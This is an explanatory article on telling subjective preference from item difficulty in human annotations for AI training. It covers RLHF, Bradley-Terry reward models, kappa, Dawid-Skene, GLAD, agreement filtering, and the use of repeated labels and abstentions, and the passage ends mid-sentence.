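# Telling subjective disagreement from difficulty in human labels used to train AI

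## What labels, difficulty and subjectivity are

AI developers pay people to label data, for example by saying what an image shows, whether a comment is abusive, or which of two chatbot responses is better. The developers then use the labels to train or test a model. People who label the same item often disagree, sometimes because one of them missed the right answer and sometimes because more than one answer is right and they prefer different ones. Both kinds of disagreement can produce the same vote count, but developers should respond to them differently.

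Suppose 100 people compare two responses to a request for a mathematical proof. One proof is sound. The other has a hard-to-spot error, such as dividing by a quantity that can be zero. Sixty people pick the sound proof and 40 pick the flawed one. The same 100 people then compare two responses to a question about descaling a kettle. Both are correct and cover the same steps, but one takes three sentences and the other three paragraphs. Sixty pick the short response and 40 the long one.

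A mathematician who reads both responses in the proof pair closely can determine which proof is flawed, and the 40 votes for it should then carry no weight. If the error had been subtler, 60 people might have picked the flawed proof, but it would still be flawed. No expert can settle the kettle pair in this way. The 40 votes for the long response are information about what 40% of these people want, and a project that deletes those votes, or penalizes the people who cast them, discards what it set out to measure.

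Both situations occur in practice. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that people can prefer fluent wrong answers to correct ones, and that one user may want detail that another finds verbose. It also lists a bias towards longer answers, because they look more helpful. So the kettle pair is purely a matter of taste only if the people who picked the long response wanted it, and did not just take length as a sign of quality.

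### Items, annotators and right answers

An *annotator* is a person who labels items, and an *item* is whatever they label, such as a question or an image. The *label* is the answer the annotator records. A *preference pair* is an item made of one prompt and two responses, from which the annotator picks the better response. Projects that ask several annotators about an item usually combine their labels into one *consensus label*, most simply by majority vote. An item is *contested* if annotators gave it different labels, whatever the cause.

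An annotator's *own answer* is the one they would give if they made no slip. *Difficulty* is how likely an item is to make annotators miss their own answers, and *ability* is how well an annotator avoids such misses, whatever their tastes. Most of the 40 people who chose the flawed proof would change their vote if someone pointed out the division by zero, so they had missed their own answer. By contrast, the people who chose the long kettle response would keep their vote if someone pointed out its length.

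*Subjectivity* is the degree to which an item has more than one right answer, so that the choice depends on who is asked. In *Distinguishing Question Subjectivity from Difficulty for Improved Crowdsourcing*, Jin and Zhu (2018) call an item objective if exactly one option is right, partly subjective if several but not all are right, and purely subjective if all are right. Their example of a purely subjective item is the question of which colour you like for a shirt. People who choose blue will also tend to choose blue for hats and trousers, and a statistical model can detect that regularity across items.

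One item can be both hard and subjective. For example, an annotator might have to pick the best of four summaries of a news article. Two are accurate, one dry and one lively, and the other two get a figure wrong. Preferring the lively summary to the dry one is a matter of taste, but an annotator who picks a summary with the wrong figure has probably missed something, so the votes can reflect both taste and mistakes. The standard methods for combining labels, from Dawid and Skene's 1979 method to the later GLAD, assume that each item has one right answer. As Jin and Zhu point out, these methods therefore cannot separate an annotator's taste from a lack of ability.

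Counting right answers is slightly awkward for preference pairs because they have only two options. Either one response is right or both are, so a pair can't have several right answers and still have a wrong one. Jin and Zhu avoid this problem by treating subjectivity as a matter of degree. They estimate the expected number of different right answers across groups of annotators with similar tastes, which for a preference pair can be anywhere between one and two.

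### Carelessness and the absence of a preference

Annotators also disagree for reasons that have little to do with difficulty or taste, the most obvious being carelessness. An annotator who is tired, or who clicks at random to finish sooner, gets easy items wrong. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) reports interviews with ten researchers who had experience of labelling projects. Several attributed errors to fatigue or to shortcuts, such as judging a text's sentiment by its keywords instead of reading it. Careless annotators need rest, feedback or removal from the project, whereas hard items need more able annotators, who usually cost more.

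An annotator may also have no settled preference to report. Converse found in 1964 that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave nearly random answers, because they had no opinion but supplied one anyway. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found similar behaviour in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses. One annotator rated the same exchange, a "Hello" followed by a greeting and an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The paper calls such a response a *non-attitude*, a term from the survey literature.

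Ghafouri and colleagues separate non-attitudes from preferences that people construct on the spot. Another annotator gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral response about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one day and evasive on another. A constructed preference still carries some information, because someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues drew the line by judging whether the content gave any plausible basis for a preference, so it depends partly on their own reading of each case. Non-attitudes differ more clearly from subjectivity. On a subjective item, people hold different views and each would give much the same answer tomorrow, while a person with no preference gives answers that change, but a single round of votes looks the same in both cases.

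### How training on human feedback uses the labels

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on preference pairs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model on examples until it answers questions instead of just continuing text. They then collect preference pairs and use them to train a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that score well.

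The annotator reads a prompt and two responses and says which response is better. Some interfaces offer a scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with or without a tie in the middle, but developers commonly reduce the answer to a choice between A and B before training.

To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the *Bradley–Terry model*. If the reward model gives responses A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the chance that an annotator prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

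P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 0.41 gives 60%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by reducing the loss, −log P(chosen over rejected), for each preference pair. The loss is close to zero when the chosen response already scores far higher, and large when the rejected response scores higher.

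In both opening examples, if the training data contain all 100 votes on each preference pair, the average loss is smallest when the predicted chance equals the share of votes, 60%. This gives the kettle responses and the proofs the same score gap, 0.41. The sound proof therefore scores only slightly higher than the flawed one, and the scores don't show that the gap between the proofs came from missed errors while the gap between the kettle responses came from different tastes.

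In the last step, the language model generates responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The score only approximates what people want, so with too much training it can keep rising while the responses get worse. Lambert discusses this problem as over-optimization. Developers limit it by penalising the language model for moving too far from its original version. Other methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the preference pairs.

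RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, developers increasingly train on the result of the check, and AI systems make many judgements that people used to make. Human comparisons are still in use. Anthropic states in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that it engages people through data-work platforms for "preference selection", among other tasks. If programs take over the checkable items, matters of taste will probably make up more of what is left for people to judge.

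### Cohen's kappa

Projects usually judge their labels by how far annotators agree. Raw agreement is a generous measure, since two people flipping coins agree half the time on a two-way choice. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators label the same 100 preference pairs, with these results.

| | Second annotator picks A | Second annotator picks B |
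| --- | --- | --- |
| First annotator picks A | 34 | 16 |
| First annotator picks B | 16 | 34 |

They agree on 34 + 34 = 68 items, so observed agreement is 0.68. Each picks A half the time, so by chance they would both pick A on a quarter of the items and both pick B on another quarter, which makes chance agreement 0.5. Kappa is (0.68 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.36. It would be 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

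Two different projects could produce this table. In one, every item has a single right answer, which is A half the time, and each annotator independently finds it with a probability of 80%. On average they are both right on 64 items and both wrong on 4, so they agree on 68. In the other project neither annotator makes mistakes, but one prefers long responses and the other short ones, and they disagree on 32 items for that reason. They agree on the remaining 68. Kappa is 0.36 in both projects because the formula uses only the four counts. The first project needs better annotators or an expert check, while the second has no errors to correct.

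A high kappa does not show that the labels are correct either. Harvey and colleagues point out that annotators can agree because they have all misread the instructions in the same way, and that agreement is not necessarily meaningful when the task is to state a preference. There is also no accepted threshold for a good value, and an earlier review counted 22 published agreement statistics, many of them mathematically equivalent. Several of the researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed knew that agreement was a poor guide to correctness, but aimed for it anyway because reviewers and other outsiders expect to see it.

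### From noise to human label variation

For decades, researchers in natural language processing, the computer processing of human language, assumed that each item had one "gold" label and that disagreement was noise. That was reasonable for questions such as whether "learn" is a verb. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025), the assumption became harder to defend once projects moved from a few experts to large crowds of annotators and from grammar to topics like hate speech. Aroyo and Welty questioned the idea of a single truth in 2015. In 2019, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski studied judgments of whether one sentence follows from another and found plausible variation in at least 20% of their data.

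*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) introduced the term *human label variation* for plausible variation in labels, as opposed to errors such as slips of attention. Plank chose "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right, and often they can. When the annotators of *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, reviewed their own disagreements, they marked many as "orthogonal", meaning that they had chosen different labels but accepted each other's as equally correct. Xu and colleagues go further and argue that preference datasets should preserve variation as an end in itself, because it reflects the plurality of human values. Their argument is good for the kettle pair but poor for the proof pair. Plank's term covers hard cases as well as matters of taste, and Plank says that the field still needs theoretical work on how to distinguish errors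 from hard cases.

Several taxonomies classify the sources of disagreement. The Aroyo and Welty scheme, which *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) summarises, has three: unclear content, unclear guidelines, and differences among annotators. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, keep roughly this division and add a distinction between systematic variation, which a model could learn, and random variation, which it could not. Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, separate ambiguity, where information is missing, from what they call polyphony, where the meaning is clear and several perspectives on it are valid. A slur that some groups have reclaimed is ambiguous until one knows who wrote it. "I hate boomers" is clear, but people differ on whether boomers can be a target of hate speech, and more context would not settle that. Some items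 involve both ambiguity and polyphony.

The scheme in Harvey and colleagues is the most practical of these, since it ties each source to a remedy.

| Source | What has happened | Suggested remedies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error | The annotator did not follow the instructions | Retrain, give feedback to or remove annotators |
| Ambiguity | The instructions do not determine the label | Improve the instructions or the set of labels |
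| Impossibility | The item does not contain enough information | Reprocess or remove the item |
| Subjectivity | The label depends on values, beliefs, opinions or assumptions | Improve the instructions or the set of labels |
| Identity | The annotator is not from the intended population | Remove annotators |

The table has no separate row for difficulty. An annotator who reads the flawed proof carefully and still misses the error has followed the instructions, and the proof contains everything needed to find the mistake. The closest row is identity, if one argues that the project should have hired mathematicians.

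The table also lists the same remedy for subjectivity as for ambiguity. It is clearly right for ambiguity. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of annotators who take "helpful" to mean informative, emotionally supportive or actionable. These annotators are answering different questions, and better instructions would get them to answer the same one. For subjectivity, whether the remedy is right depends on what the developer wants. Telling annotators to prefer short responses would settle the kettle pair, which is useful if the developer wants every response kept short. It wouldn't help a developer find out what length people like, because the annotators would be following the instruction instead of reporting their own preferences.

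## How standard quality control mistakes taste for error

Quality control is whatever a project does to keep bad labels out of its data. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (Jin, Carman and colleagues, 2018) describes two main approaches. A project can remove annotators who perform badly, or it can keep everyone and combine several labels per item so that the good labels outweigh the bad. To find the bad annotators, it can include control questions whose answers it already knows. Without such questions, it has to judge annotators by each other's labels.

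According to Jin and Zhu, this requires that most annotators be reliable and that an annotator who usually sides with the majority be more likely to be reliable than one who doesn't. Both assumptions are reasonable when every item has one right answer. The second is wrong on matters of taste, because someone with unusual preferences can disagree with the majority on every item without making a mistake.

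### Majority vote and agreement thresholds

Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018) point out in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* that majority vote treats all annotators as equally expert. It also depends on there being a right answer. If each annotator independently finds that answer more often than not, the majority will be right more often than any one of them, and adding annotators will improve accuracy. In the kettle pair, however, the vote only shows which taste is more popular, and adding annotators measures that popularity more precisely.

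With an agreement threshold, a project measures how often each annotator's labels match the consensus, or their average kappa with the other annotators, and removes anyone below a cutoff. Majority vote ignores a minority's labels only on the items where the minority was outvoted, but a threshold usually discards all of their labels, including the correct ones on objective items.

### Dawid–Skene

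Annotators differ in how often they err and in which direction. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) analyses thousands of dental X-rays that the same five dentists each checked for early decay. The dentists agreed surprisingly little, and some found decay far more often than others. A vote for "decay" should count for less if it comes from a dentist who reports it unusually often.

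Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to make this correction when nobody knows the true answers. Their method describes each annotator by a *confusion matrix*, a table with a row for each true answer and a column for each label the annotator might give. One dentist's matrix might show that they report decay on 95% of decayed teeth and on 30% of sound ones. The method estimates the matrices by *expectation–maximisation*, which often starts from the majority vote and then alternates two steps:

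1. For each item, use the current confusion matrices to calculate how likely each answer is to be the true one.
2. For each annotator, use those probabilities to re-estimate the confusion matrix, by counting how often they gave each label when each answer was probably true.

The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. In the simplest case there are two equally common answers, and each annotator is equally accurate on both. The first step then becomes a weighted vote, in which an annotator with accuracy p has this weight:

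weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. An accuracy of 90% gives a weight of 2.20, and 60% gives 0.41. Someone who is right half the time gets zero, since their votes carry no information.

The first step assumes that exactly one of the possible answers is true, and the second counts every departure from that answer as an error. Later models in this family also assume one true answer. Each of the six that Paun and colleagues compared begins by drawing a single true class for every item. Han and colleagues found that Dawid–Skene failed statistical tests of fit on the X-rays and on a set of sentence pairs, and that a model with item difficulty added could pass. Their model fits the data better, but it still gives each item one true category and so cannot represent differences in taste.

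### GLAD

Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, introduced GLAD, which stands for "Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties". It allows for some items being harder than others. For annotator i and item j, the formula is:

P(label is right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢβⱼ))

Here αᵢ is the annotator's ability, and βⱼ is positive and larger for easier items, so 1/βⱼ measures difficulty. An annotator with ability 1 has a 90% chance of labelling an item correctly if β is 2.2, and a 60% chance if β is 0.4. As items get harder, β approaches zero and everyone's chance approaches 50%. GLAD estimates the abilities, the difficulties and the true labels together, again by expectation–maximisation.

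In this formula, a label is "right" if it matches the item's one true label. Suppose six annotators prefer one response and four prefer the other. GLAD can explain the split by a low ability for the four or a high difficulty for the item, but it has no term for a difference in taste. A low ability estimate reduces the four annotators' influence on every other item, while high difficulty estimates leave the project with a list of items marked as hard that nobody had trouble judging.

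GLAD can also assign an annotator negative ability, meaning that they can tell the two answers apart but reliably give the wrong one, out of malice or because they have misread the scale. When Whitehill and colleagues added simulated annotators like this, GLAD detected them and flipped their labels, which kept the consensus accurate. The same feature does damage in a project made up entirely of taste items. An annotator who consistently prefers long responses, when most people prefer short ones, would get a negative ability, and GLAD would then count each of their votes for a long response as evidence for the short one. Han and colleagues rule this out by requiring every annotator to do better than guessing. Their method would give a consistent dissenter almost no influence, but it would not reverse the dissenter's votes.

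### A worked example with ten annotators

Suppose ten annotators label 50 objective items and 50 taste items, each with two options. Each annotator chooses their intended answer 90% of the time and the other option by mistake 10% of the time. On the taste items, six annotators share one taste and four have the opposite taste, and the consensus follows the six.

| | Agreement with consensus: objective items | Agreement with consensus: taste items | Agreement overall | Weight |
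| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The six | 90% | 90% | 90% | 2.20 |
| The four | 90% | 10% | 50% | 0 |

The four labelers are exactly as able as the six, but a 70% agreement cutoff removes all four. Log-odds weighting has the same effect because it gives them a weight of zero.

The cutoff also harms the objective items. When all ten annotators vote and ties are broken at random, the majority is wrong on about 0.09% of objective items. When only the six remaining annotators vote, it is wrong on 0.86%, almost ten times as many. Neither rate is likely to produce even one error on 50 items. The cutoff does more harm on the taste items, where it removes the views of 40% of the annotators.

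Under a plain majority vote, the consensus does not always follow the six annotators, because slips sometimes give the four a majority on a taste item. It follows the six on only about 79% of taste items. Overall agreement with the consensus is then about 85% for the six and 60% for the four, so a 70% cutoff will still nearly always remove the four. If the project instead turns those agreement rates into weights and votes again, the consensus follows the six on about 98% of taste items. Dawid–Skene reweights this way at every round, so here it gives the four less influence than a plain majority vote would.

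This can happen even when taste items make up less than half of the project. If a share t of the items are matters of taste and the consensus follows the majority's taste, a member of the minority agrees with the consensus at a rate of 0.9 − 0.8t, which falls below 70% once t exceeds 25%.

Now suppose the four had been clicking at random. They would also agree with the consensus 50% of the time, so the same cutoff would remove them, but this time removing them would help. With four random clickers among the ten, the majority is wrong on about 3.8% of objective items, and without them it is wrong on 0.86%. Agreement filters need no control questions or extra labels, and when the low scorers really are careless, the filters remove most of the errors those people cause. On the objective items alone, the filter in this example is worth using if there is at least about a one in five chance that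 the four are clicking at random.

The agreement score leaves out how often the dissenters agree with each other. Any two of the four dissenters give the same label on 82% of all items, whereas two random clickers match on only 50%. Jin and Zhu's own model, which estimates tastes along with ability, relies on patterns like this.

### The opposite mistake

Keeping every label as a legitimate perspective, in order to protect minority tastes, goes wrong on hard items. Suppose an objective item, such as a proof with a well-hidden error, is misleading enough that each annotator has only a 40% chance of getting it right. A majority of ten annotators will then be wrong about 73% of the time, and a majority of 100 about 98% of the time. The typical vote is 60 to 40 for the wrong answer, so a project that treats the split as a record of people's views will conclude that 60% of people "prefer" the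 flawed proof. A reward model trained on those votes will give the flawed proof the higher score.

Whitehill and colleagues asked 20 online annotators whether the smiles in 160 photographs were genuine "Duchenne" smiles, which involve a muscle around the eyes, or social smiles, which do not. Two certified experts in coding facial expressions supplied the reference answers. The majority vote matched the experts on only 72% of the photographs, while answering "social" every time would have matched them on 64%. The experts may have made mistakes too, since the task is hard even for them, but whether a muscle has contracted is not a matter of taste. GLAD matched the experts on 78% by giving more weight to the annotators it estimated to be more skilled.

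Standard methods can correct errors that a policy of keeping every label would leave in place. In simulations, GLAD often recovered the true label even when only a minority of annotators had chosen it. When half of the simulated images were hard, it got 4.5% of labels wrong, compared with 8.4% for Dawid–Skene and 11.2% for majority vote. A project that treats every minority as a taste group gives up these gains and mistakes the skill of able annotators who spotted an error for a difference in taste.

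Jin and Zhu note that difficulty in GLAD can lower an annotator's chance of being right towards 50% but never below it, unless the annotator's ability is negative. GLAD therefore cannot describe an item that misleads competent people. If the majority makes the same mistake on many items, any method that estimates ability from agreement may rate the few who avoided it as the poor annotators.

### What feedback projects have done

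*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early paper on human feedback, acknowledged that its comparisons had no unambiguous ground truth, especially when the two outputs were similar, and that low agreement made quality control harder for Scale AI, which supplied the labels.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes how researchers screened annotators by having them label a shared set of summaries. The researchers kept those who met a minimum for speed and for agreement with the researchers, and later dismissed the lowest performers. On one group of comparisons, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other (73%). The paper attributes much of the noise to the comparisons being "quite difficult and subjective", but it doesn't separate difficulty from subjectivity.

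When the researchers discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%. This suggests that many of their disagreements were slips that a colleague could point out, although people may also just give in during a discussion. The paper also offers some support for majority voting, since taking the most common label from three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If every comparison had been equally hard and the annotators had disagreed with the researchers independently of one another, the figure would have been about 81%. The annotators must therefore have tended to disagree with the researchers on the same comparisons, which would happen if some were harder or if the annotators shared a taste that the researchers didn't. Dropping the annotators with poor agreement did not improve the reward model.

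OpenAI used a similar screen for InstructGPT, an early language model trained to follow instructions. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the researchers compared candidate labelers' answers with their own when flagging sensitive text and when ranking several responses by overall quality. They set "soft cutoffs" of 75% agreement for both tasks. They also scored how well candidates wrote responses to sensitive prompts, and asked which topics and cultural groups candidates felt able to judge. They made the final choice using their own judgement.

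Screening on sensitive text is easy to defend if the developer has a policy and needs people who will apply it. Ranking by overall quality is harder to defend as a test, because a candidate can score poorly either by missing errors or by having different tastes from the researchers. A 75% cutoff is also demanding, since the researchers on the summarization project agreed with each other only 73% of the time, though that was a different task. Annotators who passed the screen still differed, agreeing with one another 72.6% of the time, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). OpenAI's later practice is harder to judge because, according to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), the company gave no further information on its annotators for GPT-4 and subsequent work.

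NVIDIA filtered much more heavily for HelpSteer2, a public dataset for training reward models (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). About 1,000 annotators in the United States rated responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other attributes, with three annotators per response. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points, two more annotators joined, and the project kept the three ratings that agreed most. The data supplier also removed labels from annotators who consistently had low agreement with others. The team then dropped any prompt for which the ratings of either response still differed by more than 2 points, which removed about 10% of the samples. In total, the project excluded about half of the labels it collected.

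Weighted kappa for helpfulness, which penalises large gaps between ratings more than small ones, rose from 0.465 to 0.706 and then to 0.791 after the last exclusion. Some of the first rise probably came from clearer guidelines, but selecting for agreement raises kappa whatever the quality of the labels. Suppose five people choose between two options by flipping coins. At least three will always match, so keeping the three labels that agree most gives a unanimous result on every item. The effect is weaker with five-point ratings, but selection still raises agreement.

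Wang and colleagues knew they might be discarding differences in taste. They chose the 2-point limit as a compromise because differences can also come from "inherent subjectivity or individual preferences". A reward model trained on the data ranked first on RewardBench in June 2024. However, RewardBench counts one response in each pair as correct, so it cannot detect the loss of a minority taste.

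Recent projects still remove contested items. *Omni-Reward* (2025) dropped 15% of its samples because annotators could not agree on which output was better. It gave them an explicit written criterion for each item, which leaves less room for taste and makes the exclusion easier to justify. The exclusion in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) is harder to defend. It asked people to rate explanations and removed the explanations whose ratings had a standard deviation above 1.25. The reason it gives is "the subjective nature of the task", but that does not justify the removal, because ratings are expected to vary in a subjective task.

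Filtering also seems to be more common for subjective topics, where taste matters most. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 labelling tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025. Among papers that used crowds of online annotators, 72% of those on subjective or social topics reported filtering or checking labels afterwards, compared with 62.5% of the rest. Some of those checks will have looked at something other than agreement. For rating tasks on subjective topics, majority vote was the most common way to settle disagreement, at 50%, while 25% kept the distribution of labels.

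### Whom the filters remove

*Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference* (2019) distinguishes three kinds of annotator whose labels differ from the majority's on subjective tasks: spammers, people who make occasional mistakes, and people who interpret the items differently. It argues that a filter should remove the first two and keep the third. To test whether filters do this, researchers need data in which spammers have already been identified by other means, but most projects delete spammers' labels.

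Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, considered 22 datasets and found two they could use. In one, 123 annotators, including 19 known spammers, rated 350 items for harmful language. In the other, 207 online workers, including 40 known spammers, answered a survey about their opinions of their work. The researchers scored every annotator by three methods and removed the lowest scorers a few at a time. The first method was average kappa with the other annotators. The second was MACE, a model related to Dawid–Skene that assumes an annotator either gives the true answer or spams on each item. The third was CrowdTruth, which measures agreement but gives less weight to disagreement on ambiguous items.

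In the opinion survey, no method at any cutoff classified annotators more accurately than removing nobody would have. Removing a spammer adds one correct classification and removing a genuine annotator subtracts one, so at least half of the people removed at every cutoff were genuine. Kappa and MACE did better on the harmful-language data, but only while they removed fewer than 10% of annotators. They did best at 2–4%, which is at most five people and leaves at least 14 of the 19 spammers in place. CrowdTruth soon did worse than removing nobody. Once the filters removed more than about 5% of annotators, the average ratings moved away from those of the genuine annotators, and the spread of opinion generally shrank.

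The filters failed partly because they detect the wrong behaviour. When Fleisig and colleagues added artificial spammers who answered at random, all three methods found them. But most of the real spammers had labels that looked like anyone else's, and the few who stood out tended to repeat one answer. Someone who always answers "No" will often agree with the majority if "No" is the most common answer, and on subjective items they can easily outscore a thoughtful person with unusual views.

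The results come from only two datasets, and the lists of known spammers came from manual checks and attention tests that may contain mistakes. The results also show little about which social groups are excluded. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on labelling, argues that filtering after annotation can erase minority views. However, its evidence that filters exclude LGBTQ+ people and older women at higher rates is about automated filters on the data, so it doesn't show which annotators an agreement filter removes.

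Fleisig and colleagues recommend adding evidence that doesn't depend on agreement, such as the time an annotator spends on each item and test questions with clear answers. Some recent projects on matters of taste already do this. To build a preference dataset, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) used attention tests during training and then asked for written reasons for 28% of the choices. It removed annotators who repeatedly gave poor reasons, pasted in text or seemed to have used AI to write them. *XPASS-Vis* (2026), a dataset of ratings of how attractive images are, excluded people whose ratings of the same image varied unusually widely, and people who gave nearly the same rating to everything. The first check alone would miss an annotator who always clicks 3, because those ratings are perfectly consistent. Neither check penalised anyone for unpopular taste. Together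 with a response-time limit, they reduced the data from 145 annotators to 129 and from 99,901 ratings to 87,836.

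## What must be collected to tell the two apart

The votes on the proof pair and the kettle pair both came out 60 to 40. No statistical method can recover the difference between them from those counts alone. A project has to collect more than a single anonymous vote from each annotator, and each addition, such as repeated items or a "no preference" option, helps rule out a different explanation of the split.

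### Why more votes do not help

Suppose annotators split 50–50 on a preference pair. Every annotator may have been undecided and picked at random, or half of them may always pick A and the other half always B. Either way, a randomly chosen annotator picks A with probability 0.5, independently of what the others pick. Both explanations predict the same data, so increasing the number of annotators from 100 to 100,000 only makes the estimate of 50% more precise.

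Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, add a third explanation, that nobody prefers either response but the interface makes them choose. They prove that when two explanations predict the same vote share, any test based on anonymous forced choices will be wrong at least half the time under one of them. They also show that with a 60–40 split, anywhere from none to 80% of annotators could have no preference. At 80%, 20 people out of 100 prefer the short kettle response and the other 80 divide evenly.

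Anonymous votes also hide how strongly people feel. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that when groups of people have different scores for the same responses, such votes cannot in general show which response has the higher average score. Suppose each person follows the Bradley–Terry model with their own scores. If everyone picks the short kettle response 60% of the time, the average score gap is 0.41 in its favour. But the vote is also 60% if three quarters of people pick the short response 80% of the time and the other quarter pick it 0.1% of the time. The first group has a gap of 1.39 in favour of the short response and the second a gap of 6.9 in favour of the long one, so the average gap is 0.69 in favour of the long one.

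### What repeats add

If some annotators label the same item twice, a project can measure *self-agreement*, which is how often an annotator gives the same label both times. An annotator who chooses between two labels by tossing a coin agrees with themselves half the time, while one with a fixed taste always does.

Let pᵢ be the chance that annotator i picks A on any one occasion. Record each answer as 1 for A and 0 for B, and call the annotator's two answers X₁ and X₂. If the answers are independent, annotator i picks A both times with probability pᵢ². For a randomly chosen annotator, the chance of two As is therefore the average of pᵢ², and the chance of A on each occasion is the average of pᵢ. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so:

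Cov(X₁, X₂) = average of pᵢ² − (average of pᵢ)² = variance of pᵢ

This variance measures how much annotators differ from each other in what they tend to pick, leaving out the randomness in each person's own answers. Each of the three groups of annotators below would produce a 50–50 vote.

| | Self-agreement | Agreement between different annotators | Covariance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone picks A half the time | 50% | 50% | 0 |
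| Half always pick A, half always pick B | 100% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Half pick A 80% of the time, half pick it 20% of the time | 68% | 50% | 0.09 |

In the last row, the average of pᵢ² is (0.64 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.34, and subtracting 0.5² leaves a covariance of 0.09. The covariance is always half the difference between the two agreement rates, which is often easier to calculate. Saravanan and colleagues derive the same result and call the quantity persistent disagreement. They code answers as +1 and −1, so their figures are four times as large.

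The calculation assumes that an annotator's second answer does not depend on the first, which is false if annotators remember their first answer and repeat it. Suppose everyone tosses a coin the first time, then half of them remember their answer and repeat it while the other half toss again. The covariance is then 0.125, higher than in the last row of the table, although nobody has a preference. Waiting longer before asking again reduces this problem but gives people time to change their minds, which lowers the covariance. Swapping the positions of the two responses also helps, because otherwise someone who always clicks on the left will seem to have a stable preference.

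In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (Sanders, Kriz and colleagues, 2022), annotators rated from 0% to 100% how likely it was that an image came from a video of a given event, such as a wedding. Five months later, five of the six most active annotators rated 60 of their images again. Their old and new ratings had an average correlation of 0.788, compared with 0.673 between different annotators. These figures fall short of a perfect correlation by 0.212 and 0.327, so roughly two thirds of the disagreement between annotators would probably have arisen even if the same person had given all the ratings. This estimate is rough because it rests on five unusually active people.

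On a single evenly split item, about 30 people have to answer twice before a covariance of 0.09 between their first and second answers is two standard errors above zero. Most projects can't collect that many answers for every item. They can instead compare how often annotators agree with themselves and how often they agree with each other across many items. This gives the average amount of persistent disagreement but doesn't classify each item.

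### Ties that a forced choice hides

Repeated labels from the same annotator cannot show whether the annotator is guessing because the item is hard or has no preference. In both cases the annotator answers at random each time, so the covariance between repeats is zero. The difference matters because a more able annotator could find the answer to a hard item, while further labels on a true tie waste money.

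Saravanan and colleagues show that an option to abstain fills this gap, since the share of people who use it directly measures how many have no preference. It doesn't measure persistent disagreement, so a project needs both abstentions and repeats. They tested this on three kinds of simulated items with the same vote shares: noisy ones, persistently divided ones, and ones where 35% of responses were ties or abstentions. A rule that used only single votes did little better than chance at sorting them. With repeats added, the rule identified the divided items but confused ties with noise. With abstentions but no repeats, it identified the ties but confused divided items with noisy ones. It sorted all three reliably only when it used both. The simulated annotators followed the theory's assumptions exactly, so the test doesn't show whether real people abstain when they have no preference.

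Their simulations used 512 single votes per item, and up to 64 repeat pairs and 64 votes with an abstain option. The formal guarantee requires more data because it covers the worst case. Classifying one item correctly with 95% confidence requires about 3,800 repeat pairs and 15,300 single votes when the item's values lie at least 0.2 from the cutoffs on their scale. These figures are another reason to measure persistent disagreement on a sample of items rather than trying to classify every item.

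In the examples so far, people with no preference have split evenly when forced to choose. If they lean one way instead, the vote can go against most of the people who do have a preference. Suppose 50 of the 100 people who compare the kettle responses have no preference, and 45 of them pick the short one because it is quicker to read. The other 50 favour the long response by 35 to 15, but the short response wins the overall vote by 60 to 40.

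When annotators have no tie button, their votes may often hide ties. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) analysed 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from two language models, and found that 31% were ties. However, annotators can press a tie button to avoid a difficult decision, and a single button lumps together people who find the responses equally good, people who can't compare them and people who refuse to judge. Separate buttons would distinguish these groups.

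### Close in value or hard to see

Even repeats and a tie option may not show why annotators are undecided. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the responses are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. The proof pair is the second kind.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the logarithm of the odds of picking A equals the score gap. Xing's model replaces this with:

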